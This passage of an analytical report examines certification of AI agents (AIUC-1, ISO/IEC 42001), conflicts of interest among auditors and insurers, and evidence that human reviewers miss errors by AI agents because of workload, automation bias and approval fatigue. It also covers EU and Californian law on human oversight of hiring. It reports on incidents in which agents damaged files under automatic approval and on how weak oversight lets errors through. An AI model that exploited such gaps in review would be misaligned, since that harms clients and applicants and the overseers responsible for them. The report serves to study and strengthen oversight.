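Schellman answers such concerns by saying that it only assesses clients and doesn't advise them, so its findings are free of conflicts of interest. That addresses one conflict but not the one Zeltser describes, because a firm that only assesses still needs clients to come back. Marketing adds to the concern. When AIUC and Schellman announced their partnership, AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani praised it for making certification "faster and more efficient", though speed can come from good preparation and a slow audit isn't necessarily careful.

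The objection applies equally to ISO/IEC 42001, where clients also choose their certification body. AIUC-1 has an advantage here, since a vendor that finds a lenient auditor must still pass tests that the auditor doesn't run. The ISO scheme relies instead on a national accreditation body, which earns nothing from individual certificates and can observe a certification body at work and withdraw its accreditation. AIUC itself accredits the auditors for AIUC-1. Its October partnership with the AICPA, which oversees SOC reports, could provide outside supervision, but only if the AICPA gets real authority over the auditors.

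AIUC could partly remedy this by assigning auditors to vendors from its list, at a fixed fee, so that an audit firm would gain nothing from a reputation for leniency. Vendors would probably dislike this. A firm that specialises in hospitals might also be assigned a vendor that makes shopping assistants, but AIUC could take specialisms into account.

The most important of the three problems, according to Zeltser, is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes possible. He compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings became inflated. If AIUC earns money when an agent passes and little when it fails, AIUC has a reason to let agents pass. Zeltser also cites Zack Korman, a security researcher who sees a conflict of interest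 at every step.

According to Schellman's account of the process, AIUC helps vendors close their gaps and then tests the result, which creates another conflict of interest. ISO/IEC 42006 forbids certification bodies to do this because they may be reluctant to fail their own work. AIUC isn't a certification body under that standard, so it breaks no rule, and an outside auditor reviews the evidence afterwards. But AIUC-1 also calls for independent third parties to test agents every quarter, and although AIUC doesn't own the vendor, it has a stake in whether the vendor is certified.

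### Whether the insurance helps

AIUC's founders argue that the insurance business gives AIUC a reason to be strict, because it loses money when certified agents cause losses. By contrast, the rating agencies of 2008 kept their fees when the bonds they had rated failed. According to *Why You Should Join The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, from the recruiting newsletter whyyoushouldjoin, the audit also affects the terms of the policy. Safer systems get better terms, and vendors have to fix risky systems before AIUC will insure them.

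The strength of this answer depends on how much AIUC stands to lose. Mindgard reports that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. It designs and prices the policies, while a licensed carrier issues them and is liable for the claims. AIUC earns a commission on the premiums, and that commission may include an extra amount if losses are low.

Suppose a vendor pays a premium of $100,000, of which AIUC keeps $15,000, and the agent then causes an insured loss of $2 million. The carrier pays for the loss, while AIUC loses some or all of its extra commission. AIUC may also lose the carrier's goodwill, which would be serious for a young company. This gives AIUC a real incentive to avoid such losses, but a much smaller one than the phrase "skin in the game" suggests. AIUC also earns more ordinary commission with every policy sold, which weakens that incentive.

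The incentive has two more gaps. First, vendors can buy the certificate without the insurance, and if an uninsured agent causes a loss, AIUC suffers only damage to its reputation. Second, an insurer can cover an unsafe agent as long as it knows how unsafe the agent is, because it can charge more for a bad risk. AIUC therefore has a good reason to test accurately but less reason to refuse a certificate, and the broker sees the certificate but not the premium.

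AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which the Institute for Law & AI has republished, addresses the same problem on a larger scale. It responds to proposals for the state to set safety goals and license private organisations to verify that AI developers meet them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has developed one version, and a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026 would require the largest developers to retain such verifiers. Supporters argue that legislators understand AI less well than the companies that build it, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. They say private verifiers would be closer to the technology and that competition would keep them effective.

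*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticizes the last step because developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers, who would then compete to please the companies they judge. Competition improves a service for its buyer, and here the buyer wants to pass. Licensing verifiers helps only if the government notices lax ones and acts before something goes wrong. The same concern applies to the auditors that six AI companies have promised the White House they will hire by the end of December.

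The essay proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer would assess the developer's risk and stake its own capital on the assessment. If it were lenient with a dangerous developer to win the contract, it would have to pay the resulting claims.

Zeltser counts insurance among AIUC's conflicts of interest, while this essay proposes it as the remedy. The two arrangements differ mainly in whose money is at risk. In the essay's scheme, the company that judges the risk also pays the claims, and developers can't opt out. With AIUC-1, according to Mindgard, AIUC judges the risk, a carrier pays most of the cost, and vendors can decline the policy. The carrier therefore has a stronger motive than AIUC to check whether AIUC's tests are any good, and its willingness to renew the arrangement after a few years of claims would be better evidence about AIUC-1 than anything AIUC publishes.

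Even if insurance were compulsory, developers would still choose their insurers, and an insurer can win business with low prices for years before the large claims arrive. Insurers also have no financial reason to look for losses that nobody claims for. If the broker's agent underpays a thousand clients by £8 each and none of them notices, no insurer pays anything, though an auditor who compared refunds with policies might find the error in an hour.

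## Whether the required oversight catches errors

An auditor can confirm that an employee approves the insurance broker's refunds, but most oversight clauses are written on the assumption that she would stop a wrong one. For that to be true, the reviewer must see the case, have the information to judge it, have enough time, have the authority to reject it, and notice the error. If each of these five conditions held nine times in ten, independently of the others, all five would hold only 59% of the time.

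### Whether anyone sees the case

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its developers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026, using 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews). The company roughly reached its target after ten months. By then the number of pull requests was 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers was only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load had doubled.

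| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that a person approved without comment stayed at about half. The share that developers later reversed did not rise, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. This is somewhat reassuring, but developers reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem with it.

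Whether people review a pull request seems to depend more on the volume of pull requests than on whether AI wrote the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. People formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and typically 8 percentage points fewer of those that did. The gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor. For people who run fleets of agents, the review rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before they had such tools, and it later fell below 30%. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 surveyed code reviewers reported having more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common.

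Users of agents also choose manual approval less often as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. They had apparently shifted from approving each action to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed.

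Claude Code's default setting required approval before it altered anything. Anthropic changed this on 14 August 2026 for several paid plans, where new sessions now start in "auto mode" and a classifier (a program that sorts actions into safe and risky) determines which actions are blocked.

### What the reviewer is shown

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports about agents and files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt showed the agent's command but not its effect on the files. For example, a user who approves the routine-looking command "python3 setup.py" authorises everything in that script.

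Showing reviewers more of an agent's work doesn't necessarily help them catch errors. In three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but important errors when they read an agent's long record of its steps. A new interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Whether staff like such an interface is therefore probably a poor guide to whether it makes them more accurate.

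Evidence can also persuade a reviewer of something false. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer questions about skin conditions, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer with its sources. Accuracy over 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The most important cases for oversight are those where the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. In these, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when none of the sources seemed to support the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when one did.

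The numbers are small, and the physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, so those already inclined to accept the answer may have judged the source more generously. But the gap is large, and it supports AIUC's advice to rely on records of what an agent did rather than on the agent's explanation of why it did it.

### Whether there is time

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses the constraint on review as

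V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of outputs that need review, L the time one proper review takes, and C the reviewers' available time. If V grows and the firm hires nobody, L has to shrink or some outputs go unreviewed. *Flow-by-Flow* cites patent examiners as evidence of what happens next. When a promotion cut the hours they had for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

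Time pressure had a different effect in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathology experts who estimated whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a sample. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgement because the AI gave a wrong one. Working against the clock left that rate unchanged, but their errors became larger. (The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so the experts must have accepted a higher share of its wrong advice.)

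Developers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when in a hurry. Repeated approval may therefore be weak evidence of how much they trusted the agent.

### How people use their authority

Reviewers who are allowed to reject an output may seldom do so. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people corrected fewer of an AI system's wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. A rule that a colleague must review every correction, like the one in the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix, could also discourage corrections.

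People may also use their authority badly. The European Commission published an experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They followed a discriminatory system as often as one designed to be fair. When they overrode the advice, they followed their own prejudices, such as those about which nationalities were reliable, according to the EU Policy Lab (2024). The German economic research institute ZEW (2023) reports a similar problem in American courts. One study found that if judges had followed an algorithm's recommendations, they would have jailed considerably fewer people without making the public less safe.

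A log full of overrides therefore doesn't prove that oversight is working. Someone has to check whether the changed decisions were better.

### Automation bias and approval fatigue

The last step, catching errors, depends most on the individual. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and for half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group given sound advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

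Automation bias probably explains much of the difference, but not necessarily all of it. The physicians with flawed advice were misled in three cases, and they also lacked the good advice that the others received. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much each contributed to the difference.

An older experiment also compared good advice with bad advice, not with unaided work, and found a much larger drop. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Very experienced readers gave correct ratings 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80% and 20%. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, after ten correct ones that had built up the readers' trust.

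Approval fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention as approval requests accumulate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of it. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

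Usage data support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. That alone proves little, because most prompts are for safe commands, but the same users reject 39% of the agent's plans. People seem to engage more with plans than with repeated requests to run commands.

Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the commands the testers reviewed, and the testers blocked only 6 that it allowed. Adding human approval would therefore have raised the total from 937 to 943. Anthropic was justifying a commercial decision with this experiment, and its testers weren't working on their own projects, so a mistake had no consequences for them. A developer whose own database was at risk might have caught more, but the comparison is still hard to dismiss.

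When a command is plainly dangerous, a person may add almost nothing to a good automated check. This may not be true of a £150 refund to a client who never cancelled, because the command looks normal and the evidence of the mistake is in the client's file. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Some evidence suggests that experiments exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with automation bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited online pieceworkers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Where experts did something close to their real job, the bias was much weaker or absent. This is a good reason not to apply the 13.6% to every workplace, but it is less reassuring for a firm that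 gives approvals to whichever junior employee is free.

### How many errors get through

A simple calculation shows how time and volume work together. *Flow-by-Flow* puts the number of undetected errors at

V × p × (1 − d)

where p is the share of outputs with an error and d the share of those errors that reviewers catch. All the figures that follow are invented.

Suppose the broker's agent writes 200 renewal letters a day and 10 of them (5%) contain an error. Two employees each spend five hours a day reviewing the letters, which allows three minutes per letter. At that pace they catch 60% of the errors, so four wrong letters reach clients each day.

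Now the manager halves the review time to 90 seconds a letter. If the employees respond by reading half of the letters properly and approving the rest unread, they catch 30% of the errors, and seven wrong letters go out. If they read every letter faster, the result depends on how quickly they find errors. Suppose they miss the same share of the remaining errors in each 90 seconds of reading. They miss 40% in 180 seconds, so in 90 seconds they miss the square root of 0.4, about 63%, and roughly six wrong letters go out.

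More often, the time to review each letter halves without anyone deciding it should, because the agent starts writing twice as many letters. Something similar happened to the code reviewers in the study by He and colleagues.

| Situation | Letters a day | Wrong letters | Share caught | Caught | Sent to clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three minutes each | 200 | 10 | 60% | 6 | 4 |
| Review time halved | 200 | 10 | 30% | 3 | 7 |
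| Output doubled, same staff | 400 | 20 | 30% | 6 | 14 |

In the last row, the employees catch six errors a day, as they did at the start, but the number of wrong letters reaching clients has more than tripled. A manager who watches the log of corrections will see no change. Complaints might eventually reveal the increase, but a client whose premium is slightly too high may pay without complaining.

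### When review makes the result worse

The calculation assumes that reviewers never spoil a correct letter. Suppose they wrongly "correct" 2% of the good ones. With 200 letters and three minutes each, that adds about four errors to the four they miss, which is still better than the ten the agent made. But if a new model cuts the agent's error rate to 1%, it makes only two errors a day. The reviewers catch one of them, more or less, and introduce four. Review reduces the number of errors only if

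p × d > (1 − p) × f

where f is the share of correct outputs that reviewers spoil. The better the AI gets, the harder this condition is to meet. (Errors can differ in seriousness, of course, and catching one ruinous mistake may be worth several clumsy edits.)

Experiments on people and AI working together are consistent with this. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) better than people working alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

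*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the same researchers' earlier analysis for generative AI. It used AI agents to find the studies and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments also measured the AI alone.

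*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial in which physicians with AI did better than those with conventional resources, but not reliably better than the AI alone.

"The better of the two" is a demanding comparison, since an employer often doesn't know in advance which will be better. The experiments also cover many kinds of collaboration, not only checking, but they do undermine the idea that adding a person to a process automatically makes it more accurate. In the 2026 analysis, teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this finding is exploratory. At the broker, the employee might leave the arithmetic to software and check what only she knows, such as whether the client phoned last week to withdraw the cancellation.

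### What helps reviewers

Reviewers can improve with the right help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them deliberately wrong. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other models. That group scored 7.6 points higher, but the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be small.

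AI can also do part of the checking. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court cases met the requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a claim. Across 204 cases, people with an AI assistant were more accurate and took 24% to 34% less time.

Better AI may make its users less careful, though. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read applications less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. A traffic light that is nearly always right could have the same effect.

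### HAISTE and the missing test

A firm could test how well its oversight works. HFES has proposed a standard for such tests, called Human-AI Systems Test and Evaluation (HAISTE). It would assess the joint performance of people and AI, including whether people detect the AI's mistakes and react appropriately, and whether working with AI worsens their own performance. At the broker, a tester might plant wrong refunds and count how many the employees pay.

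HAISTE is still far from usable. HFES set up its working group in October 2024 and announced the proposal in August 2025. In January 2026, Materials Evaluation's *In Development* listed it among newly notified projects, as BSR/HFES 900-202x. HFES's spring 2026 list of standards included a draft on computer workstations but nothing from HAISTE, and no public draft appears to have followed by December. HFES calls the planned document an "industry guidance standard", so even the finished text may not set a pass mark.

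HFES has published a standard on a related subject, ANSI/HFES 400-2021. It defines nine "human readiness levels" for judging whether a technology is ready for people to use safely and effectively, and the upper levels involve tests with representative users. The scale is for tracking a project and doesn't specify how many errors an overseer should catch.

The main standards in use don't require this test either. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to check that its controls work but lets it choose the measure. AIUC-1's quarterly adversarial tests cover the agent but not the employee who approves its actions, and ISO 18587 sets out the qualifications a post-editor needs. NIST's framework calls for organisations to assess their oversight processes, but this is voluntary and the framework sets no method. The European draft prEN 18229-3 comes closest because it has a heading on testing for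 automation bias, but it is unfinished and mainly addresses providers.

In August 2026 NIST also released a draft method for organisations to design their own AI evaluations, with comments open until October, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). A firm could try to adapt it to test its reviewers, but firms that design their own tests won't get comparable results.

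The Parliament Magazine published an argument for mandatory tests of human oversight before today's agents existed, while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. Its example was the self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018. The car alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision, and any realistic test would have shown that nobody can take over in that time.

Tests of office work are harder to design well. The planted errors have to be about as rare and as subtle as real ones, or reviewers will be unusually alert. Testers should also count how often reviewers change correct outputs to incorrect ones. A small test gives only an imprecise estimate. If the broker's employees catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. A small firm might need months to collect enough cases, which is a fair objection to making the test compulsory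 for everyone. The objection is much weaker for a bank, or for a supplier that sells the same agent to a thousand brokers.

### What oversight is worth if it misses most errors

Defenders of human oversight can reply that catching errors is only part of its purpose. A client whose refund is £50 short needs someone who can open the file, see what happened and pay the difference. If nobody has that job, the client may have to argue with the AI agent that made the mistake. A named overseer has to respond, and she can do this well even if she would never have spotted the error herself.

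Weak review is also better at finding repeated faults than isolated ones. Suppose a bad instruction produces the same error in ten letters, and the reviewer has a 13.6% chance of noticing it in each. If those chances are independent, she will notice at least one about 77% of the time. She can then stop the run and have the instruction fixed, if she has the authority and someone investigates the cause instead of just correcting the letter.

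In a related argument based on its usage data, Anthropic says that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters and doesn't require approving every action. The higher interruption rate among experienced users supports this, as does how often people reject plans. This suggests focusing human attention on a few decisions that people will actually think about, such as the agent's plan for the day.

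The reply is a good argument for keeping a person in charge, but it doesn't justify counting her approval as a reliable safeguard. The firm can correct an error afterwards only if somebody notices it and it can still be undone. Naming an overseer who couldn't realistically have caught the error may just give the firm someone to blame. If the broker's approvers catch one wrong refund in seven, the manager shouldn't raise the agent's cap from £200 to £2,000 on the grounds that a person approves every payment.

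## What binding law requires that voluntary standards do not

A firm may conform to a voluntary standard even if the overseer it names has no realistic chance of catching errors. But in some kinds of work, including hiring, the firm may be breaking the law.

Suppose a hotel group with 3,000 staff advertises for a front-desk manager in Lisbon. Overnight, an AI agent scores the 400 applications from 0 to 100 and drafts rejections for the 300 people below 60. In the morning, a recruiter presses "send all". One applicant scored 54 because the agent treated the two years she spent caring for her father as unexplained unemployment. The group holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate whose scope includes recruitment.

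### When the AI Act's duties begin

The EU's AI Act reserves its main oversight duties for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act doesn't define "agent" and classifies systems by what people use them for, so calling the software an agent makes no difference. An agent that screens CVs is high-risk, while one with the same architecture that summarises meeting notes is subject only to transparency duties.

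Most of the high-risk duties don't apply yet because an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026. According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time. The dates below come from the amended articles, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and from the timeline in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026.

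| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Staff AI literacy (Article 4) | 2 February 2025, in a softer form since 27 July 2026 |
| Penalties (Article 99) | 2 August 2025 |
| Telling people they are dealing with an AI system (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
| Right to explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 on paper |
| Oversight, deployers' duties and impact assessment for uses such as hiring (Articles 14, 26 and 27) | 2 December 2027 |
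| Oversight and deployers' duties for AI in regulated products (Articles 14 and 26) | 2 August 2028 |

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the right to explanation, and the Omnibus did not postpone it. But the right covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify hiring systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A company could therefore argue, probably correctly, that nobody can use the right against it before then.

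The Act also exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market or in service when the duties start, until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The hotel group could install its agent in November 2027 and never come under Article 26, as long as the design stayed much the same. Agents change so often that few will stay exempt for long, but a vendor could argue for years about whether a new model is a significant change in design.

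### The five abilities in Article 14

Article 14 binds the provider, which here is the company that sold the group its agent. The provider must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out five things that the overseers must be able to do:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies
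- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state

The recruiter would have to know that the agent handles career gaps badly and that a score of 54 doesn't measure how well someone would do the job. She would also have to be able to move the applicant onto the shortlist and stop the emails. A product that gave her only a ranked list and a "send all" button would probably not meet these requirements.

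Article 14 requires the provider to make these abilities possible but doesn't oblige anyone to use them. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" also qualifies the whole list. Nannini and colleagues infer that the Act doesn't require a person's approval before every action. How much oversight a system needs depends on the findings of its risk management. Nannini and colleagues add that reviewing actions afterwards isn't enough if an irreversible action would leave an unacceptable risk. In hiring, a rejection is easy to reverse while the job is open but almost impossible to reverse once someone else has signed the contract, so a review the next morning might be enough, but the next month would be too late.

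Article 14 sets the number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Exceptions are possible for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Awareness seems a weak remedy for automation bias, since even the AI-trained physicians in the Pakistani trial did much worse when the advice was flawed. Like the voluntary standards, the Act doesn't specify what share of errors an overseer must catch. But a court can interpret the Act's word "effectively", and might reasonably decide that oversight which misses nearly everything isn't effective.

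### What Article 26 requires of the employer

The hotel group is a deployer, and from December 2027 its duties will come mainly from Article 26. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the group must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support".

The Act doesn't mention time, but "support" could plausibly include it. If the recruiter has twenty minutes for 400 applications, she has three seconds for each. Article 26 also preserves the group's freedom to organise its own resources for the purpose of carrying out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. That freedom would be a poor defence if three seconds per application made those measures impossible.

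The group must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the agent presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authority. It must report a serious incident immediately. The Act's definition of a serious incident, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. If the agent marks down every candidate who has taken time off to care for a relative, most of those candidates may be women, and the group could have to report the discrimination as a serious incident.

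An employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace. This clearly covers a receptionist who applies internally for the manager's job. Outside applicants aren't yet workers, but a separate paragraph requires the employer to inform anyone the system makes, or helps to make, a decision about. Neither duty gives the people it covers a veto. Member states may pass laws that protect workers better, and employers and unions may agree on stricter rules.

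Most private employers don't have to carry out the Act's fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) when they use AI in hiring. The requirement covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. The hotel group would therefore be exempt, but a public hospital that screened nurses with the same agent would have to describe who could be harmed and how people oversee the system, and send the results to the authority.

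An employer can become a provider without intending to. If someone in the group's HR department instructs a general-purpose agent to rank applicants, the group has changed the agent's purpose to a high-risk one. Under Article 25, the group then takes on the provider's duties, including technical documentation and a conformity assessment. The original developer normally has to help, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the developer's terms of use may be enough to leave the group to meet these duties alone.

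### Human involvement under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, so a job applicant doesn't have to wait for the AI Act. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as losing a job opportunity normally would.

Three exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where an employer relies on the contract or on consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. European data protection authorities have accepted that a company with tens of thousands of applications may need automation to produce a shortlist. With 400 applications, the group would find it harder to show that it couldn't manage without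 automation.

The group would first argue that the decision wasn't solely automated because the recruiter pressed the button. Under the authorities' guidelines, a token gesture isn't enough. Oversight should be meaningful and carried out by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning in 2023 to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had made the decisions, but the court found that their involvement was hardly more than symbolic. The involvement of the recruiter who presses "send all" seems similarly limited.

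More careful review by the recruiter might still not be enough. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a German credit agency argued before the EU's Court of Justice that it only calculated scores and that the lenders who received them made the decisions. The Court held that producing a score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If the recruiter reads every application but almost never departs from the agent's ranking, the applicant could argue that the ranking decided her case.

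The comparison is imperfect because the credit agency and the lender were separate companies, and the Court worried that this split would otherwise leave a gap in people's legal protection. That risk is smaller for the hotel group, which runs the agent itself. Still, under *SCHUFA*, a recruiter's actual influence matters more than her place in the procedure.

Another judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerned a woman who could not get a mobile phone contract costing about ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula was not enough. If the company says the explanation would reveal a trade secret, an authority or court must weigh that interest against the person's right to the explanation. Such an explanation could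 show the Lisbon applicant that the agent had counted two years of care against her.

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to reword Article 22, so anyone who relies on it should check the current text.

### Human involvement in California

Suppose the hotel group uses the same agent to fill a job in San Diego. The California Privacy Protection Agency has written rules on automated decision-making technology under the state's consumer privacy law, which also protects job applicants. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, including hiring, must comply by 1 January 2027.

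The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. For a person's part to count as involvement, she must meet three conditions:

- she knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- she reviews and analyses the output and any other information relevant to the decision
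- she has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

This definition is the most usable of the three because an investigator could check each condition separately. The recruiter in the example might meet the first and third conditions but would fail the second, since she opened no applications.

An earlier draft of the rules also covered technology that substantially facilitated a human decision, but the agency removed that provision before adopting them. Under the final text, a recruiter who reads each file but always follows the score probably counts as involved, whereas under *SCHUFA* the same habit could make the decision automated.

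| | AI Act | GDPR, Article 22 | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person must know | The system's capacities and limits, and how to interpret its output | Enough to be competent to change the decision | How to interpret the output and use it to decide |
| What she must look at | The Act sets no list | All the relevant data | The output and any other relevant information |
| Authority | Necessary authority, with the ability to override | Authority to change the decision | Authority to make or change the decision |
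| Reliance on the output | She must be able to stay aware of automation bias | Strong reliance can make the decision automated | No limit in the definition |
| If her involvement isn't real | The employer may breach Article 26 | The employer needs an exception and must provide safeguards | The employer owes notice, access and sometimes an opt-out |

As the last row of the table shows, the AI Act requires oversight for every high-risk system, while the GDPR and the California rules use human involvement to determine which decisions they cover. A company that properly involves a person in a decision therefore avoids most of the duties those two impose on automated decisions.

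This gives employers a reason to claim that someone reviewed the file. A proper review of 300 rejections at three minutes each would take the recruiter 15 hours, while pressing "send all" takes a second. The legal definitions exist largely to stop companies from getting the benefit of a review without doing one. Whether the definitions succeed depends on evidence of what the recruiter did, and a log that records only her click won't do much to help her employer show that she reviewed the applications.

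### What the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate helps with

The certificate is more useful to the group for some legal duties than for others.

| The group's legal duty | What the management system contributes | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| Assign competent overseers with authority (AI Act, Article 26) | Records of training and competence | Giving a named person the authority to override the agent |
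| Follow instructions and monitor the system (Article 26) | Checks on intended use and on whether controls work | Suspending use and notifying the authority when required |
| Keep logs for six months (Article 26) | A logging control, if the group selected it | Making sure the logs last that long |
| Support staff's AI literacy (Article 4) | Training and awareness | Very little |
| Assess the impact on data protection (GDPR) | An assessment of the effects on applicants | Showing that the processing is necessary and proportionate |
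| Inform workers and applicants (Article 26) | A place to assign the task | The notices themselves |
| Explain a decision (GDPR; AI Act, Article 86) | Some of the records | The explanation |
| Let a person look again and hear the applicant (GDPR) | Trained staff | The whole procedure |

The group's AI policy must commit it to meeting its legal duties, so a good auditor would ask about all of these. But the audit doesn't verify legal compliance, so the certificate can't show that the applicant in Lisbon got her notice.

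The certificate could also help if the group breaks the law. Under Article 99 of the AI Act, an authority deciding on a fine considers whether the breach was intentional or negligent and which technical and organisational measures the company had taken. Three years of honest internal audits would be good evidence on both points. But they could count against the group if the auditors had reported the "send all" habit and nobody had acted on it.

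### What the rejected applicant can do

If the Lisbon applicant had only the ISO standard to rely on, she could complain to the hotel group and then to its certification body. But nobody would have to tell her that an agent had scored her, and the certification body couldn't put her back on the shortlist. The rejection email is unlikely to mention the group's certificate, so she probably wouldn't know that there was anyone to complain to.

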